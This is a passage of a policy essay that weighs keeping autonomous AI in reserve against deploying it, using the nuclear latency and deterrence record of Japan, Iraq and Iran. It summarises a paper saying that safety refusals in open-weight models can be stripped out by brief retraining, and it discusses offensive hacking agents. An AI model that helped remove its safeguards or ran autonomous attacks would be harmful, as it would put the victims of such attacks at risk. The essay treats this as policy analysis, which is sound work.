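# Holding Autonomous AI in Reserve: Capability Latency as an Alternative to Deployment

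## Latency, hedging and the argument that defence requires autonomous AI

Nuclear latency is the possession of the materials, plants and skills to make nuclear weapons quickly, without having made any. Neighbours of a country in that position know that it could have a bomb before long, and may treat it with some of the caution they would show a country that had one. A government or company that feared attack by autonomous AI could try the same arrangement. Autonomous AI here means systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software or machines without a person approving each step. The government or company could keep the means to field such systems without building them, or build them and leave them switched off. Either form of held-back capability is a reserve. Little has been written about this kind of reserve, so much of the relevant material comes from nuclear strategy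 and industry and applies to AI only by analogy.

### Latency and hedging

In *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, the report of a 2014 workshop at the Wilson Center in Washington, Pilat counted technologies, facilities, materials, expertise and resources as parts of latency, and attributed it to nuclear technology having both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, so a country can acquire this latent capability without ever wanting a weapon.

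Hedging adds intent to latency, meaning that a state wants nuclear weapons or at least wants to keep the option of building them. Later writers build on the definition in Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002), which describes hedging as a national strategy of "maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable option" for acquiring nuclear weapons fairly rapidly, based on a domestic capacity to produce them within several weeks to a few years. *Living with nuclear hedging* (Bowen and Moran, 2015), a study of Iran, shortens this to "nuclear latency with intent". Two features of Levite's definition matter for AI. A bluff counts as hedging as long as others believe it, and the time range is wide enough to include both a country that could arm itself during a crisis and one that would finish long after the crisis had ended.

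Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, divide the path to a nuclear weapon into stages. A latent state is more than two years from a weapon, and a hedging state more than six months. A threshold state could have one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. A state that has made the components but not assembled them needs weeks at most, perhaps only hours. Levite and Dalton also reserve the word "latency" for capacity built with no weapons motive. A looser usage suits AI better, since nearly every AI capability has some commercial motive. Here latency means the capacity, whatever the reason for it, and hedging means the deliberate policy of keeping the option open.

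Japan is the standard example. Levite and Dalton judge that it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. Yet it has followed three principles since 1967, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026): not to possess nuclear weapons, not to produce them and not to allow them into its territory. The government is now reviewing these principles. Scholars disagree about whether this is hedging. Samuels and Schoff cite Mike Mochizuki, who thinks it made sense for Japan to retain a latent capability, and Llewelyn Hughes, who rejects the label but concedes that the door to a Japanese bomb "remains ajar".

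The dispute over the label matters in practice. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argued that intelligence analysts and academics had seen an intention to build weapons in nuclear activity that had other motives. Rivals will probably make a similar mistake about anyone who holds AI in reserve, and assume they intend to deploy it.

Analysts usually express how close a state is to having a nuclear weapon as breakout time, the time between deciding to break its commitments and having one. Because the whole path is hard to observe, they tend to count only the time needed to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, which the International Atomic Energy Agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Levite and Dalton warn that this shortcut can be very misleading, since a usable weapon also requires a warhead, a delivery vehicle, forces trained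 to handle it and a strategy.

For AI, breakout time is the time from the decision to build a withheld capability to the first usable version. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses the term in asking how countries could verifiably roll back their AI. It warns that breakout times may be very short, even with limited computing power, once AI systems can automate AI research. Estimating breakout time from a count of chips alone could mislead as badly as estimating nuclear breakout time from kilograms of fissile material alone, but people will be tempted to do it because computing power is easier to count than the other ingredients.

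### From a tool model to an autonomous agent

A tool model answers requests and takes no actions of its own. An autonomous AI system, or agent, works towards a goal over many steps, taking actions along the way. Suppose a company's network shows a strange login at three in the morning. With a tool model, an analyst pastes in the log, reads the model's opinion and decides whether to shut the account. An agent with the right permissions reads the log without prompting, traces what else the account has accessed, shuts it and looks for other signs of entry, and the analyst finds out afterwards.

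The trained model may be the same in both cases. Much of the difference is scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a loop in which to plan and act. The rest is training for long tasks and permission to act on real systems. A builder can stop at any point along the way, and a finished agent that has run only in a sealed test environment has not been deployed. Deployment, or fielding, means putting a system to work on real tasks with access to real systems, and internal deployment means doing so only inside the developer.

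Ordinary AI agents are already widely used in 2026 to write and test software, among many other tasks, so it is too late for a government to keep every agent in reserve. Governments can still decide how to treat the most capable systems and those that people supervise least, such as an agent with authority to defend a national network, or to strike back at an attacker's, without anyone approving its actions. Ordinary agents may support a reserve of such systems roughly as a civilian nuclear power industry supports a latent nuclear state, by keeping engineers in practice and equipment in place. This comparison is based on the nuclear record, and nobody has yet tested it on AI.

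### The defensive-necessity argument

The case against holding back runs in four steps:

1. Others will field autonomous AI, whatever the defender does.
2. Such systems act faster than people, and at a scale people cannot match.
3. Only systems of a similar kind can answer them.
4. So the defender must field autonomous AI too, before the attack comes.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defends the first step for computer security with an argument about costs. A sophisticated break-in used to take months of expert work, so attackers reserved such attacks for a few valuable targets. They attacked everyone else with crude automated tools that followed fixed rules and exploited only publicly known flaws. An AI agent can adapt to each system it meets and probe thousands of them at almost no additional cost per target.

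An attacker's agent therefore does not need a high success rate. The best agents in the paper's survey of benchmarks scored 12.5 per cent on CVE-bench, which tests whether they can generate attacks, and 28.9 per cent on CyberGym, which asks for inputs that trigger a flaw in a large software project. Those figures date from the start of 2026 and are a poor guide to the newest models, but the argument does not depend on higher scores. A criminal who pays almost nothing for each attempt can profit from succeeding once in eight.

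Zhuo and colleagues examine the usual safeguards developers could use to prevent this (filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, screening its outputs, restricting access) and find that each fails against an attacker who controls the model. Open-weight models give attackers that control, because their trained parameters are public and anyone with the hardware can run and modify them. A little retraining on a small dataset can remove the refusals. One developer's restraint therefore does not deprive attackers of AI agents. Zhuo and colleagues call attacks by such agents "inevitable", which seems a fair word for crime, given the incentives, but is more of a forecast for states. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), written for the American nuclear weapons laboratories, is more cautious, stating that a nation may suddenly be able to harness machine intelligence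 at massive scale for strategic advantage.

The argument from speed predates the current models. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argued that machines' reaction times would give autonomous weapons a decision-making edge over human-controlled ones and let their owners fight faster. Zhuo and colleagues expect something similar in software, with failures spreading through infrastructure faster than people can respond. The 2019 paper also shows why speed is an awkward reason to field autonomous systems. Leaders who have time to think are more likely to step back from nuclear use, and fast systems on both sides reduce that time. Leaders who fear for their regime or their command systems may then strike first. The paper allows that autonomous systems could sometimes give leaders more time instead, for example by making military communications more resilient. But a defender who fields fast systems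 to keep up also speeds up the crisis for everyone.

The third step, that only autonomous AI can counter autonomous AI, has the least support. Zhuo and colleagues assert that defence at human scale is insufficient and that only offensive agents let a defender predict what an attacker's agents will do. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a Hoover Institution essay on hostile uses of AI, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) make the weaker claim that countermeasures "will probably also involve advanced AI". Advanced AI need not be autonomous. A tool model that finds a flaw for a programmer to fix is also a countermeasure. Standing defences, which run all the time and need no activation, such as patching, monitoring and backups, also provide much of their protection without matching the attacker's capabilities. For example, a good backup restores a wiped disk however quickly the attacker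 wiped it.

### Where a reserve departs from the argument

Even if the first three steps hold, a defender can reject the fourth. If a defence will need autonomous AI on the day of an attack, the system must be available that day, but it does not follow that it must already be running the day before. The argument must also assume that nobody could finish a withheld system, or switch it on, soon enough to matter, and its supporters seldom state this assumption.

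That premise depends on two lengths of time, both measurable in principle. The first is activation time, the whole delay from the first sign of an attack to a working reserve. It includes noticing the attack, deciding to respond, preparing the system and connecting it to whatever it is to defend. The second is the time the attack needs to do harm that the defender cannot accept. A reserve is enough if activation time is shorter; otherwise the fourth step holds, and the defender has to rely on something that is already running. The dispute is therefore more about timing than about whether autonomous AI is useful for defence, and people who agree that it is useful can still disagree about fielding it.

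The kind of threat matters as much as its speed. Zhuo and colleagues model an attacker who wants money, is short of skilled labour, lacks a state's resources, and seeks the largest total profit across many victims. Such attacks are constant, so a defender who held a reserve against them would have to activate it at once and never stand it down, which amounts to deploying it. Zhuo and colleagues' evidence is a good reason to strengthen standing defences and perhaps to assign ordinary agents to them. It is much less relevant to a rare, deliberate attack by a state with the most capable systems, which is the case where a reserve makes most sense.

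Zhuo and colleagues call for benchmarks that cover every stage of an attack, agents trained to find flaws in real software instead of following a scripted workflow, and rules that confine offensive agents to audited cyber ranges, which are closed networks for practice. Developers would then distil what those agents learn into other agents that can only defend. The offensive agents would be in constant use, but never on a live network, and only the defensive agents derived from them would be deployed.

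Zelikow and colleagues draw a similar analogy, though they do not discuss latency and expressly leave autonomous combat systems aside. They point out that vaccine designers work with dangerous pathogens, and sometimes develop them, in costly high-containment laboratories. The analogy supports having something dangerous to study inside a facility designed to contain it.

Both works count against a reserve made up only of plans and chips, but not against one that includes a working system. Zhuo and colleagues hold that defenders must master offensive AI before their adversaries do, which a government with only plans and chips would not have done. A government that built the system, studied it in a sealed range and kept it there could accept most of their argument. It would still need to address activation time, because an agent that has never seen the live network may need a long time to become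 useful on it.

### "AI latency" as insurance against losing access

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, published in May by the law and security site Lawfare, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) borrow the term latency from nuclear strategy, where Japan is their clearest example. They argue that Europe has to spread AI through its economy and public services, but that the best systems are mostly American or Chinese and a foreign government or company could cut off access. They reject the two usual remedies. Building a sovereign European digital stack would cost $300 billion and take a decade, by an estimate they cite, and simply adopting foreign AI would leave Europe with no fallback. As a middle course they propose "AI latency", in which Europe would be able to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis without having to own a frontier model in the meantime.

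They propose a coalition of willing countries because agreement across the whole continent would take too long. Each country must first have a national centre of open-source skill, which in France might be the company Mistral. The programme has five elements.

- A flagship programme would distil, fine-tune and repeatedly adapt leading open-weight models, in a permanent laboratory. To distil a model is to train a new one on its answers. The authors' precedent is SEA-LION, a state-backed Singaporean programme that builds on foreign open-weight models such as LLaMA and Qwen.
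- The coalition would invest in strategic datasets and shared computing power on its own soil.
- It would develop talent for the whole process, from data engineering to deployment and safety, so that the knowledge does not sit only with foreign vendors.
- Governments would buy some open-source AI and routinely practise switching between suppliers.
- Members would agree in advance on what activates the latent capacity. Sudden export restrictions would be one such threshold, and loss of remote access to models in critical sectors another. The authors want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, the alliance's mutual-defence clause, and expect paralysis without it.

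Much of this would also serve a reserve of autonomous AI, especially the last element, a condition agreed in advance that permits or requires activation. Both kinds of reserve need such a trigger. But Ward-Jackson and McBride set out to solve a problem of access, and autonomy raises a different problem. In their account, Europe holds back from the frontier because it cannot afford to compete there, and it would use the best models every day for as long as it could get them. The holder of an autonomy reserve could field the system but chooses not to, because the system is dangerous or because fielding it would provoke others.

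A supplier's refusal is hard to miss, whereas a defender may have to detect an attack and identify the attacker before any trigger can operate. Ward-Jackson and McBride don't specify how fast "rapidly" is, and perhaps they don't need to, since a ministry that has lost its chatbot can manage for a while. A network under attack by autonomous agents may not be able to wait. "Good enough" is also a comfortable standard for keeping public services running but a doubtful one against an opponent with better systems. They also insist that their latent capacity would not be an idle reserve, because the engineers who maintain it would do useful commercial work in peacetime. A system that its owner keeps out of use for safety reasons mostly lacks that advantage.

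An article on military readiness from the Modern War Institute at West Point recommends building the capacity to produce drones, ground robots and unmanned ships now, while the software to steer them is still imperfect, so that the hardware is ready "the moment software catches up". The engineering is close to that of a reserve, because the autonomy itself is the unfinished part. But the proposal aims to field the finished systems as soon as possible, whereas a reserve combines the same preparation with a decision to wait.

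*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and collects the standard objections to them. These are that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military device while AI is a general-purpose technology, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do much of the work, that experts disagree about the risks, and that the technology moves fast and unpredictably. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because it can supply concepts and cautionary lessons and widen the range of policies people will consider. On that view, AI policy can borrow distinctions from the nuclear record, such as those between capacity and intention or between a component and a weapon. Numbers such as the three to six months do not carry over, because they are specific to centrifuges and warheads.

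### The work a reserve involves

A defender who still wants to hold autonomous AI in reserve first needs to examine the nuclear record. Much of the idea's appeal rests on latent deterrence, the hope of discouraging an attack by the prospect of a capability one does not yet have, and states have tried that with nuclear weapons. The defender must then choose how far to build before stopping: at the chips and the staff, at a tool model without scaffolding, or at a finished system kept under lock, as some AI companies now do. That choice largely determines the breakout time, which somebody has to measure, and the activation time, which must be short enough to respond to a real attack.

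A reserve can also deteriorate while unused, though vaccine makers and munitions plants have long experience of keeping idle capacity in working order. Even a well-maintained reserve loses value if rivals catch up, and a pause can speed this up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates that when two countries halt AI development, the time the follower would need to draw level keeps shrinking because computing power continues to grow. To deter rivals, the reserve's owner must give them convincing evidence about a system that has never run in the open, without revealing how to copy it. Someone must also have the authority to switch it on and know beforehand what evidence would justify doing so. How these problems can be solved will differ by threat, and so will whether a reserve can replace deployment.

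## What the nuclear record shows about deterring without weapons

In March 1977 Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav general, warned that anyone who attacked his country would push it into building nuclear weapons. Whether it had to start, he added, "depends least of all on Yugoslavia". Yugoslavia had reactors and a small plant for separating plutonium, but no bomb. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (Fuhrmann, 2024), the first chapter of his book *Influence without Arms*, opens with this threat and examines whether threats to build nuclear weapons can deter an attack. Earlier writers had mostly asserted or dismissed the idea, but Fuhrmann develops a full theory of it. He concludes that latent deterrence sometimes works, under fairly narrow conditions.

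### How a threat can work without a weapon

Deterrence means persuading a challenger to leave things as they are by changing what it expects to gain or lose. A defender can do this by denial, which makes the attack likely to fail, or by punishment, which makes it costly even if it succeeds. Both have the same three requirements:

1. Capability: the defender must be able to deny the gains or impose the costs.
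2. Credibility: there must be some chance that the defender will carry out the threat. A small chance may be enough if the cost is terrible.
3. Assurance of restraint: the challenger must believe that it will escape punishment if it holds back.

Nuclear-armed states rarely struggle with assurance, because hardly anyone expects an unprovoked nuclear strike. Assurance can be a serious problem for a latent state, because rivals gain nothing by leaving it alone if they think it will build the bomb whatever they do.

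Fuhrmann describes three kinds of threat that a state without a bomb can make. In one of these, deterrence by proliferation, the state threatens only to build weapons. President Nasser of Egypt did this in 1961, when he declared that his country would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them. The punishment involves no physical damage, but other governments want to avoid it because a new nuclear power limits their military options, might have an accident, and embarrasses whichever leader provoked it into arming.

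In deterrence by delayed attack, a state threatens that if war starts, it will build a bomb and use it. This is somewhat plausible because even nuclear-armed states tend to consider using nuclear weapons late in a war. President Nixon ordered his nuclear alert over Vietnam in October 1969, about four years after the first American combat troops arrived. Deterrence by doubt relies on rivals suspecting that the state already has a weapon. Threats to proliferate are the easiest of the three to believe, but they are the mildest and the hardest to combine with a convincing promise of restraint.

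For AI, the equivalents would be threatening to field the held-back system, threatening to field it and strike back in the same conflict, and leaving rivals unsure whether it is already running. Nobody has tested any of these. The analogy is also imperfect because Fuhrmann's mechanisms work mainly by punishment, whereas a reserve built for defence would work mainly by denial. Delay weakens denial more than punishment, because a nuclear counterattack that comes a year late is still a catastrophe for the attacker, while a defence that comes online after the attack has ended does nothing to stop it.

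### Delay, cost and instability

Delay weakens deterrence by Fuhrmann's latent state in three ways. First, the challenger may not think far enough ahead. Any American official knows that attacking North Korea could lead to nuclear war, but it takes more imagination to see that invading an unarmed country could produce a nuclear-armed one. Second, the challenger may expect to escape punishment, either by stopping the weapon with sanctions, inducements or bombing, or by winning before it is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union took little more than a month to conquer Poland in 1939, and even a four-year war carries no nuclear risk if the defender is five years from a weapon. Third, people discount future harm, and a leader who provokes a rival into arming may have left office by the time it does. Discounting matters most for threats to proliferate, since that punishment is modest to begin with.

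Breakout is also expensive for the state that threatens it. The United States spent $5.5 trillion on its nuclear forces between 1940 and 1996, according to a Brookings Institution estimate that Fuhrmann cites. A state that arms today can also expect sanctions and strained alliances. It can carry out the threat only once, because countries seldom give up nuclear weapons. South Africa is the only one to have built its own and then dismantled them all. Rivals know this, so they dismiss the threat when little is at stake. When Russian military planes briefly entered Japanese airspace in January 2006, Japan scrambled fighters, but Russia had no reason to fear that Japan would build a bomb in response. This obstacle may be smaller for AI, because an owner who can switch a system off can make the same threat again. However, rivals who responded by fielding their own systems might not switch theirs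 off.

The most serious obstacle is instability, because latent capability can provoke the attack its owner hoped to prevent. Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered striking an adversary's nuclear plants. Rivals may also start arming themselves, or use force to settle unrelated disputes while they still have a military advantage.

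Fuhrmann's solutions are sensitive nuclear technology, high stakes and restraint. By sensitive technology he means plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and other governments have to know that the state has them. These plants matter because producing the material takes up most of the time needed to build a bomb. On average, countries have needed about six years to show that the technology worked and ten to produce significant quantities. Eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuges and seven have succeeded. A state with working plants has therefore already completed the slowest step. It has also spent money and angered other governments, which a bluffer would probably not do.

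His comparison of Argentina and Belgium in the early 1980s is useful for planning a reserve. Both countries were about equally far from a bomb, and Belgium could plausibly have built one first. But only Argentina worried other governments. It had an active programme, whereas Belgium's reprocessing plant had stopped operating in 1974. Belgium's know-how had little deterrent value once it was no longer visibly in use.

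High stakes make the threat of breakout believable because they can outweigh its drawbacks. In May 1982, for example, American officials thought that if Britain inflicted a humiliating defeat on Argentina in the Falklands, Argentina would almost certainly develop a nuclear capability. Restraint means having the plants but avoiding anything useful only for weapons, such as certain work on explosives or a test site, and complying with non-proliferation treaties. It gives rivals less reason to strike first. Deterrence by proliferation depends entirely on restraint, because rivals who expect the state to build a bomb anyway have no reason to hold back. But restraint undermines deterrence by doubt, which requires rivals to suspect that the state already has a bomb.

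Fuhrmann predicts that these solutions will fail if the technology or the stakes are missing. With both but no restraint, delayed attack and doubt may still deter, but the risk of provoking an attack is higher. Even with all three, he expects the benefits to be small and inconsistent.

### Iraq's crash programme

Immediately after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, Saddam Hussein launched a crash programme to produce a crude nuclear weapon by April 1991. The date was ambitious, but Iraq had spent much of the previous decade building nuclear infrastructure. Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition forces, feared that Iraq might already have a device to use against his troops. Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later wrote that Saddam's drive for a nuclear capability had been "hanging like a specter over the desert".

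The US-led coalition attacked anyway, beginning its air campaign on 17 January and the ground war on 24 February. Four days later, President Bush declared Kuwait liberated. Iraq was defeated several weeks before its own deadline for building a nuclear weapon, and Fuhrmann thinks it is unclear whether it could have finished one if the war had lasted a few more months.

Fuhrmann uses the episode to illustrate deterrence by doubt, because Iraq made its enemies consider the possibility of a bomb it did not have. The worry did not stop them, so deterrence failed. The episode is more informative about timing. Iraq planned on about eight months and had less than seven, even though it chose when the crisis would start and its enemies waited more than five months before striking, advantages that the victim of a surprise attack would not have.

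### Japan and its ally

Estimates of how quickly Japan could build a bomb vary widely. Fuhrmann cites a 1999 assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency that Japan could have at least a crude device within a year. Other analysts think two years more reasonable, and some say under six months. Samuels and Schoff, in *Japan's Nuclear Hedge*, found estimates of a decade or more. Much of the difference arises because some analysts were estimating the time needed for a single bomb and others for an arsenal that could survive an attack. A secret 2006 study for the Japanese government concluded that even trial production of a miniaturised warhead was at least three to five years away.

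Japan had enough plutonium for a nuclear arsenal but lacked other requirements. At the end of 2011 it owned 44.3 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it held in France and Britain. One American expert estimated in 2013 that the plutonium in Japan alone was enough for 1,000 weapons. According to Samuels and Schoff, Japan lacked expertise in warhead design, reliable delivery vehicles, a command system, a way to protect weapons from a first strike, and somewhere to test them safely. A planner relying on latent deterrence would have to decide which of these a rival expects to see before taking the threat seriously.

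It is also unclear whom Japan's latency deters. Albessard (2022), in *Japan's Nuclear Latency*, argues that Tokyo uses it both to limit Chinese and North Korean aggression and to push Washington into stronger security guarantees. The evidence for the second use is better. In a 1971 memo that shaped Japanese defence policy, Takuya Kubo of the Japan Defense Agency recommended that Japan be able to develop nuclear arms at any time, so that the United States would worry about proliferation and want to maintain the alliance. Kubo doubted that Japanese nuclear weapons would deter anyone else, because he thought Japan was too small and crowded to come out ahead in a nuclear exchange and expected adversaries to see that.

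Samuels and Schoff report that Japanese politicians have since mentioned the nuclear option when Japan's neighbourhood became more dangerous, and Washington has responded with reassurance, as it did after the North Korean tests of 2006, 2009 and 2013. But the American guarantee makes Japan a poor test of latent deterrence against enemies. China and North Korea have had to consider an American nuclear response throughout, so nobody can tell how much of their caution, if any, is due to Japan's plutonium.

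### Virtual arsenals and the race to rearm

Most of the older debate is about a world in which every nuclear power has dismantled its warheads but kept the ability to rebuild them. Jonathan Schell, a disarmament advocate, proposed this in *The Abolition* (1984). With no warheads ready to launch, the risk of a nuclear war by accident or miscalculation would fall. An aggressor would still hold back, knowing that its victim could rearm and retaliate. Schell compared this to chess players becoming good enough to call off a game four moves before checkmate instead of two. Later writers called this ability to rebuild a virtual nuclear arsenal. Michael Mazarr, the main advocate of virtual arsenals in the 1990s, thought they could greatly reduce nuclear danger, but conceded that the concept was too undeveloped for a final case for it.

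Fuhrmann recounts that critics doubted leaders would see so far ahead. Michael Quinlan, a former official in Britain's Ministry of Defence, thought it imprudent to count on such foresight everywhere in the world. The strategist Colin Gray called the idea of a latent deterrent "appallingly poor".

The international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz made the more damaging objection. If a crisis began between two rivals without warheads, each would fear that the other would rearm first and use its brief superiority to threaten or attack. Each would therefore have reason to rearm immediately, even if both preferred to stay disarmed. Herman Kahn had called this kind of contest a "mobilization war", and Thomas Schelling had warned in 1962 that a state afraid of losing one might attack at once with whatever weapons it had. Owners of rival AI reserves could face the same pressure to activate them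 first.

No such world has existed, so neither side could settle the argument with evidence. India and Pakistan came closest in the 1990s, when they needed only hours or days to assemble a weapon, but Levite and Dalton count them as already past the threshold because they had made the components.

Much of the criticism also concerns whether latency can replace an arsenal. Fuhrmann points out that latency could be worse than an arsenal and still deter something. Which of these two issues matters for an AI reserve depends on what other governments do. A government that holds back while its rivals field autonomous AI is in something like Japan's position, without nuclear weapons among nuclear-armed neighbours. If all the leading powers hold back together, the debate about virtual arsenals and the fear of a race apply more directly.

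### Why the statistical studies disagree

Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach published a dataset on nuclear latency in 2015. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, summarises them as finding that latent states are less likely to become targets in a dispute. Two years later, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that "latency by itself provides few security benefits" and does not broadly substitute for an arsenal.

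One likely reason for the disagreement is that "latent states" are a mixed group. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, use the term for states with a working enrichment or reprocessing capability, and count 32 that have had one. Five of them never had a weapons programme: Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain. Seventeen others had one at some point, and the remaining ten went on to acquire the bomb. If latency protects restrained states but endangers those racing for a weapon, its average effect could be close to zero even though it matters in both groups. Fuhrmann criticises both earlier studies, including his own, for not identifying the conditions under which latency deters.

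Cause and effect are also hard to separate. In their statistical work, Whitlark and Mehta find that alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity lead states to acquire latency, while energy needs generally do not. Rivalries also lead to conflict, so latent states might suffer more attacks than others even if latency protects them. Alliances with nuclear powers probably prevent some attacks, so some of the protection attributed to latency may come from allies. These biases have opposite effects, and a simple correlation cannot show which is larger.

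Fuhrmann designed his 2024 book to deal with some of this. He separates states with only laboratory-scale production from those whose plants could make enough material for at least one bomb, and restrained programmes from unrestrained ones. He tests his predictions on international crises, serious military disputes, leverage within alliances, preventive strikes and decisions to arm, using methods intended to isolate causal effects. He also includes twenty case studies of what leaders believed. This design is better than a single average across all latent states, but there are only 32 such states, so each category is small and a few countries could change the result.

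### How much latency is useful

Tristan Volpe studies how states use nuclear latency to extract concessions. In Brewer's summary, Volpe finds a "sweet spot" once a state can produce fissile material. A state with less capability has trouble convincing rivals that it could build a bomb. A state with much more has trouble convincing them that it will refrain, so they have little reason to make concessions. Volpe suggests that the same tension may also affect deterrence.

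Fuhrmann partly disagrees. He expects states closer to a bomb to have more influence in general, and he thinks even advanced states can signal restraint by keeping to treaties and avoiding work that is useful only for weapons. The dispute is over whether a state can become so capable that its promises of restraint are unbelievable, whatever else it does. For AI, the answer affects how far to build before stopping.

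Allies seem the easiest to bargain with. Whitlark and Mehta cite West Germany, which used its latency to drive a hard bargain with the United States in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Iran also gained something from its adversaries in 2015, when it accepted limits on its programme but kept its enrichment technology. Its next attempt was less successful. In 2021, after the United States had left that agreement, Iran began enriching uranium to 20 and then 60 per cent. An article in War on the Rocks, an American security journal, suggests that Iran probably hoped to press Washington into returning to the agreement or signing a new one. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that the latest round of talks, held in Geneva in February 2026, had ended without a deal. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the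 next day.

### Iran, on the threshold and under attack

By October 2023, when the Hamas attack on Israel set off a regional war, Iran could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for its first bomb within weeks. Brewer judges that Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions. It could make fissile material, it had a lot at stake, and its programme was not clearly for weapons. If Fuhrmann's theory was right, Iran should have been able to deter its adversaries.

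For about six months, Iran's nuclear threshold status seemed to work as a deterrent. Iranian officials publicly praised its power, and Iran took visible steps to improve its ability to make weapons-grade uranium. Brewer thinks this initially helped dissuade the United States from responding more forcefully to attacks by Iran's proxies. During the conflict, Iranian officials also threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if their enemies crossed certain lines.

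Then Iran's other defences began to fail. *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*, from the Middle East Institute, NUS, describes how Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, lost many of its leaders and fighters, and how the fall of Bashar al-Assad in Syria in December 2024 cut an important route between Iran and Hezbollah. According to Brewer, Iran's leaders came to see their ability to build a bomb as both more important to their security and a serious vulnerability. They stopped brandishing it, tried to calm the region, and quietly advanced their work on weaponisation. In June 2025 Israel, later joined by the United States, bombed Iran for twelve days, hitting the nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. Brewer concludes that, over the whole period, Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew.

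The strikes also count against part of Fuhrmann's argument. He had written that once a country has operational enrichment or reprocessing plants, it may be too late to attack them without unacceptable consequences, because there are many of them, they are often well protected, and attacking them may release radiation. He cited Fordow, which is about 300 feet under a mountain, as one example of a well-protected plant.

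Uncertainty about its uranium did not protect Iran afterwards either. On 27 February 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it could give no information on the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. The attack that began the next day killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) argued that the first strikes had already largely neutralised the nuclear programme, and that the targets now included Iran's potential to rebuild it. On that reading, Iran's latency was one of the targets.

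The intense fighting wound down in April. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that in mid-November inspectors still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA estimates that this would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that the agency also does not know exactly where a declared enrichment plant at Isfahan is. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites since June 2025. On 15 November Iran's deputy foreign minister ruled out access to those sites until the war is definitively over and Iran's conditions are met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès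 à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The bombing destroyed much of the visible programme but also ended the inspections that had shown outsiders what Iran had.

Iran is a strong case for the sceptics because it had a great deal of latency and good reason to use it, yet the countries it most wanted to deter attacked it twice. Defenders of Fuhrmann's theory can reply that he predicted latent deterrence could fail even in good conditions, and that Iran's restraint was doubtful. Grossi had pointed out that no other country without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to such levels. American intelligence agencies judged until mid-2024 that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable weapon, so whatever restraint it had shown seems to have weakened at about the time deterrence did.

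The reply is plausible but risks circular reasoning. If analysts decide after every failure that restraint must have been missing, no case can count against the theory. They need to assess restraint before the crisis, using evidence that outsiders can observe. Volpe's account fits Iran with less adjustment, because it was easy to believe Iran's threat to build a bomb and hard to believe its promise not to.

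Governments may draw opposite conclusions. Levite and Dalton expect some states, possibly including Iran, to decide that only actual weapons are enough, and others to reconsider the drawbacks and risks of approaching the threshold. *Will Iran Get the Bomb?*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that Iran has more incentive than ever to seek a weapon, but that having one would not guarantee a credible deterrent. Interest in latency continues elsewhere despite the war. Many South Korean politicians openly call for it, and in June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a categorical ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law.

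### Conditions to test on another technology

None of these cases clearly shows latency alone stopping a determined attacker. The favourable evidence consists of leverage over allies, a few months of apparent American caution towards Iran, and a disputed correlation. Still, the cases differ in ways a planner could check before relying on AI, or any other withheld capability, as a deterrent.

1. Rivals know about the capability and take it seriously. Argentina met this condition in the early 1980s and Belgium did not. The test is whether rivals' own threat assessments mention it. How an owner could show them an AI system it has never fielded is a separate problem.
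2. The defender can finish and use a first version before the attacker gets what it wants. Iraq could not. A cautious planner would compare the longest credible estimate of breakout time with the shortest credible attack.
3. The attacker cannot destroy the capability first at a price it will accept. Iran relied on buried and dispersed sites, and they did not prevent the strikes. For another technology, the planner should count the sites, people and copies that an attacker would have to reach.
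4. The defender has enough at stake to justify the cost of breakout. Rivals will ignore the threat in minor disputes, so the planner should be able to name the attacks that would justify carrying it out.
5. Rivals believe that the defender will hold back as long as they do. The planner can list in advance the steps that have no use except attack, and check whether the defender has taken any of them. Iran's weaponisation work was a step of this kind.
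6. Something else protects the defender until the capability is ready. Japan has the American alliance. Iran had missiles and proxies, and when these weakened, latency did not make up for them.

Failing these tests has different consequences. If a reserve is too slow, or rivals have never heard of it, it will probably just fail to deter. But if rivals can destroy the reserve and expect its owner to use it no matter what they do, they have a reason to attack.

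## Choosing how far to build before stopping

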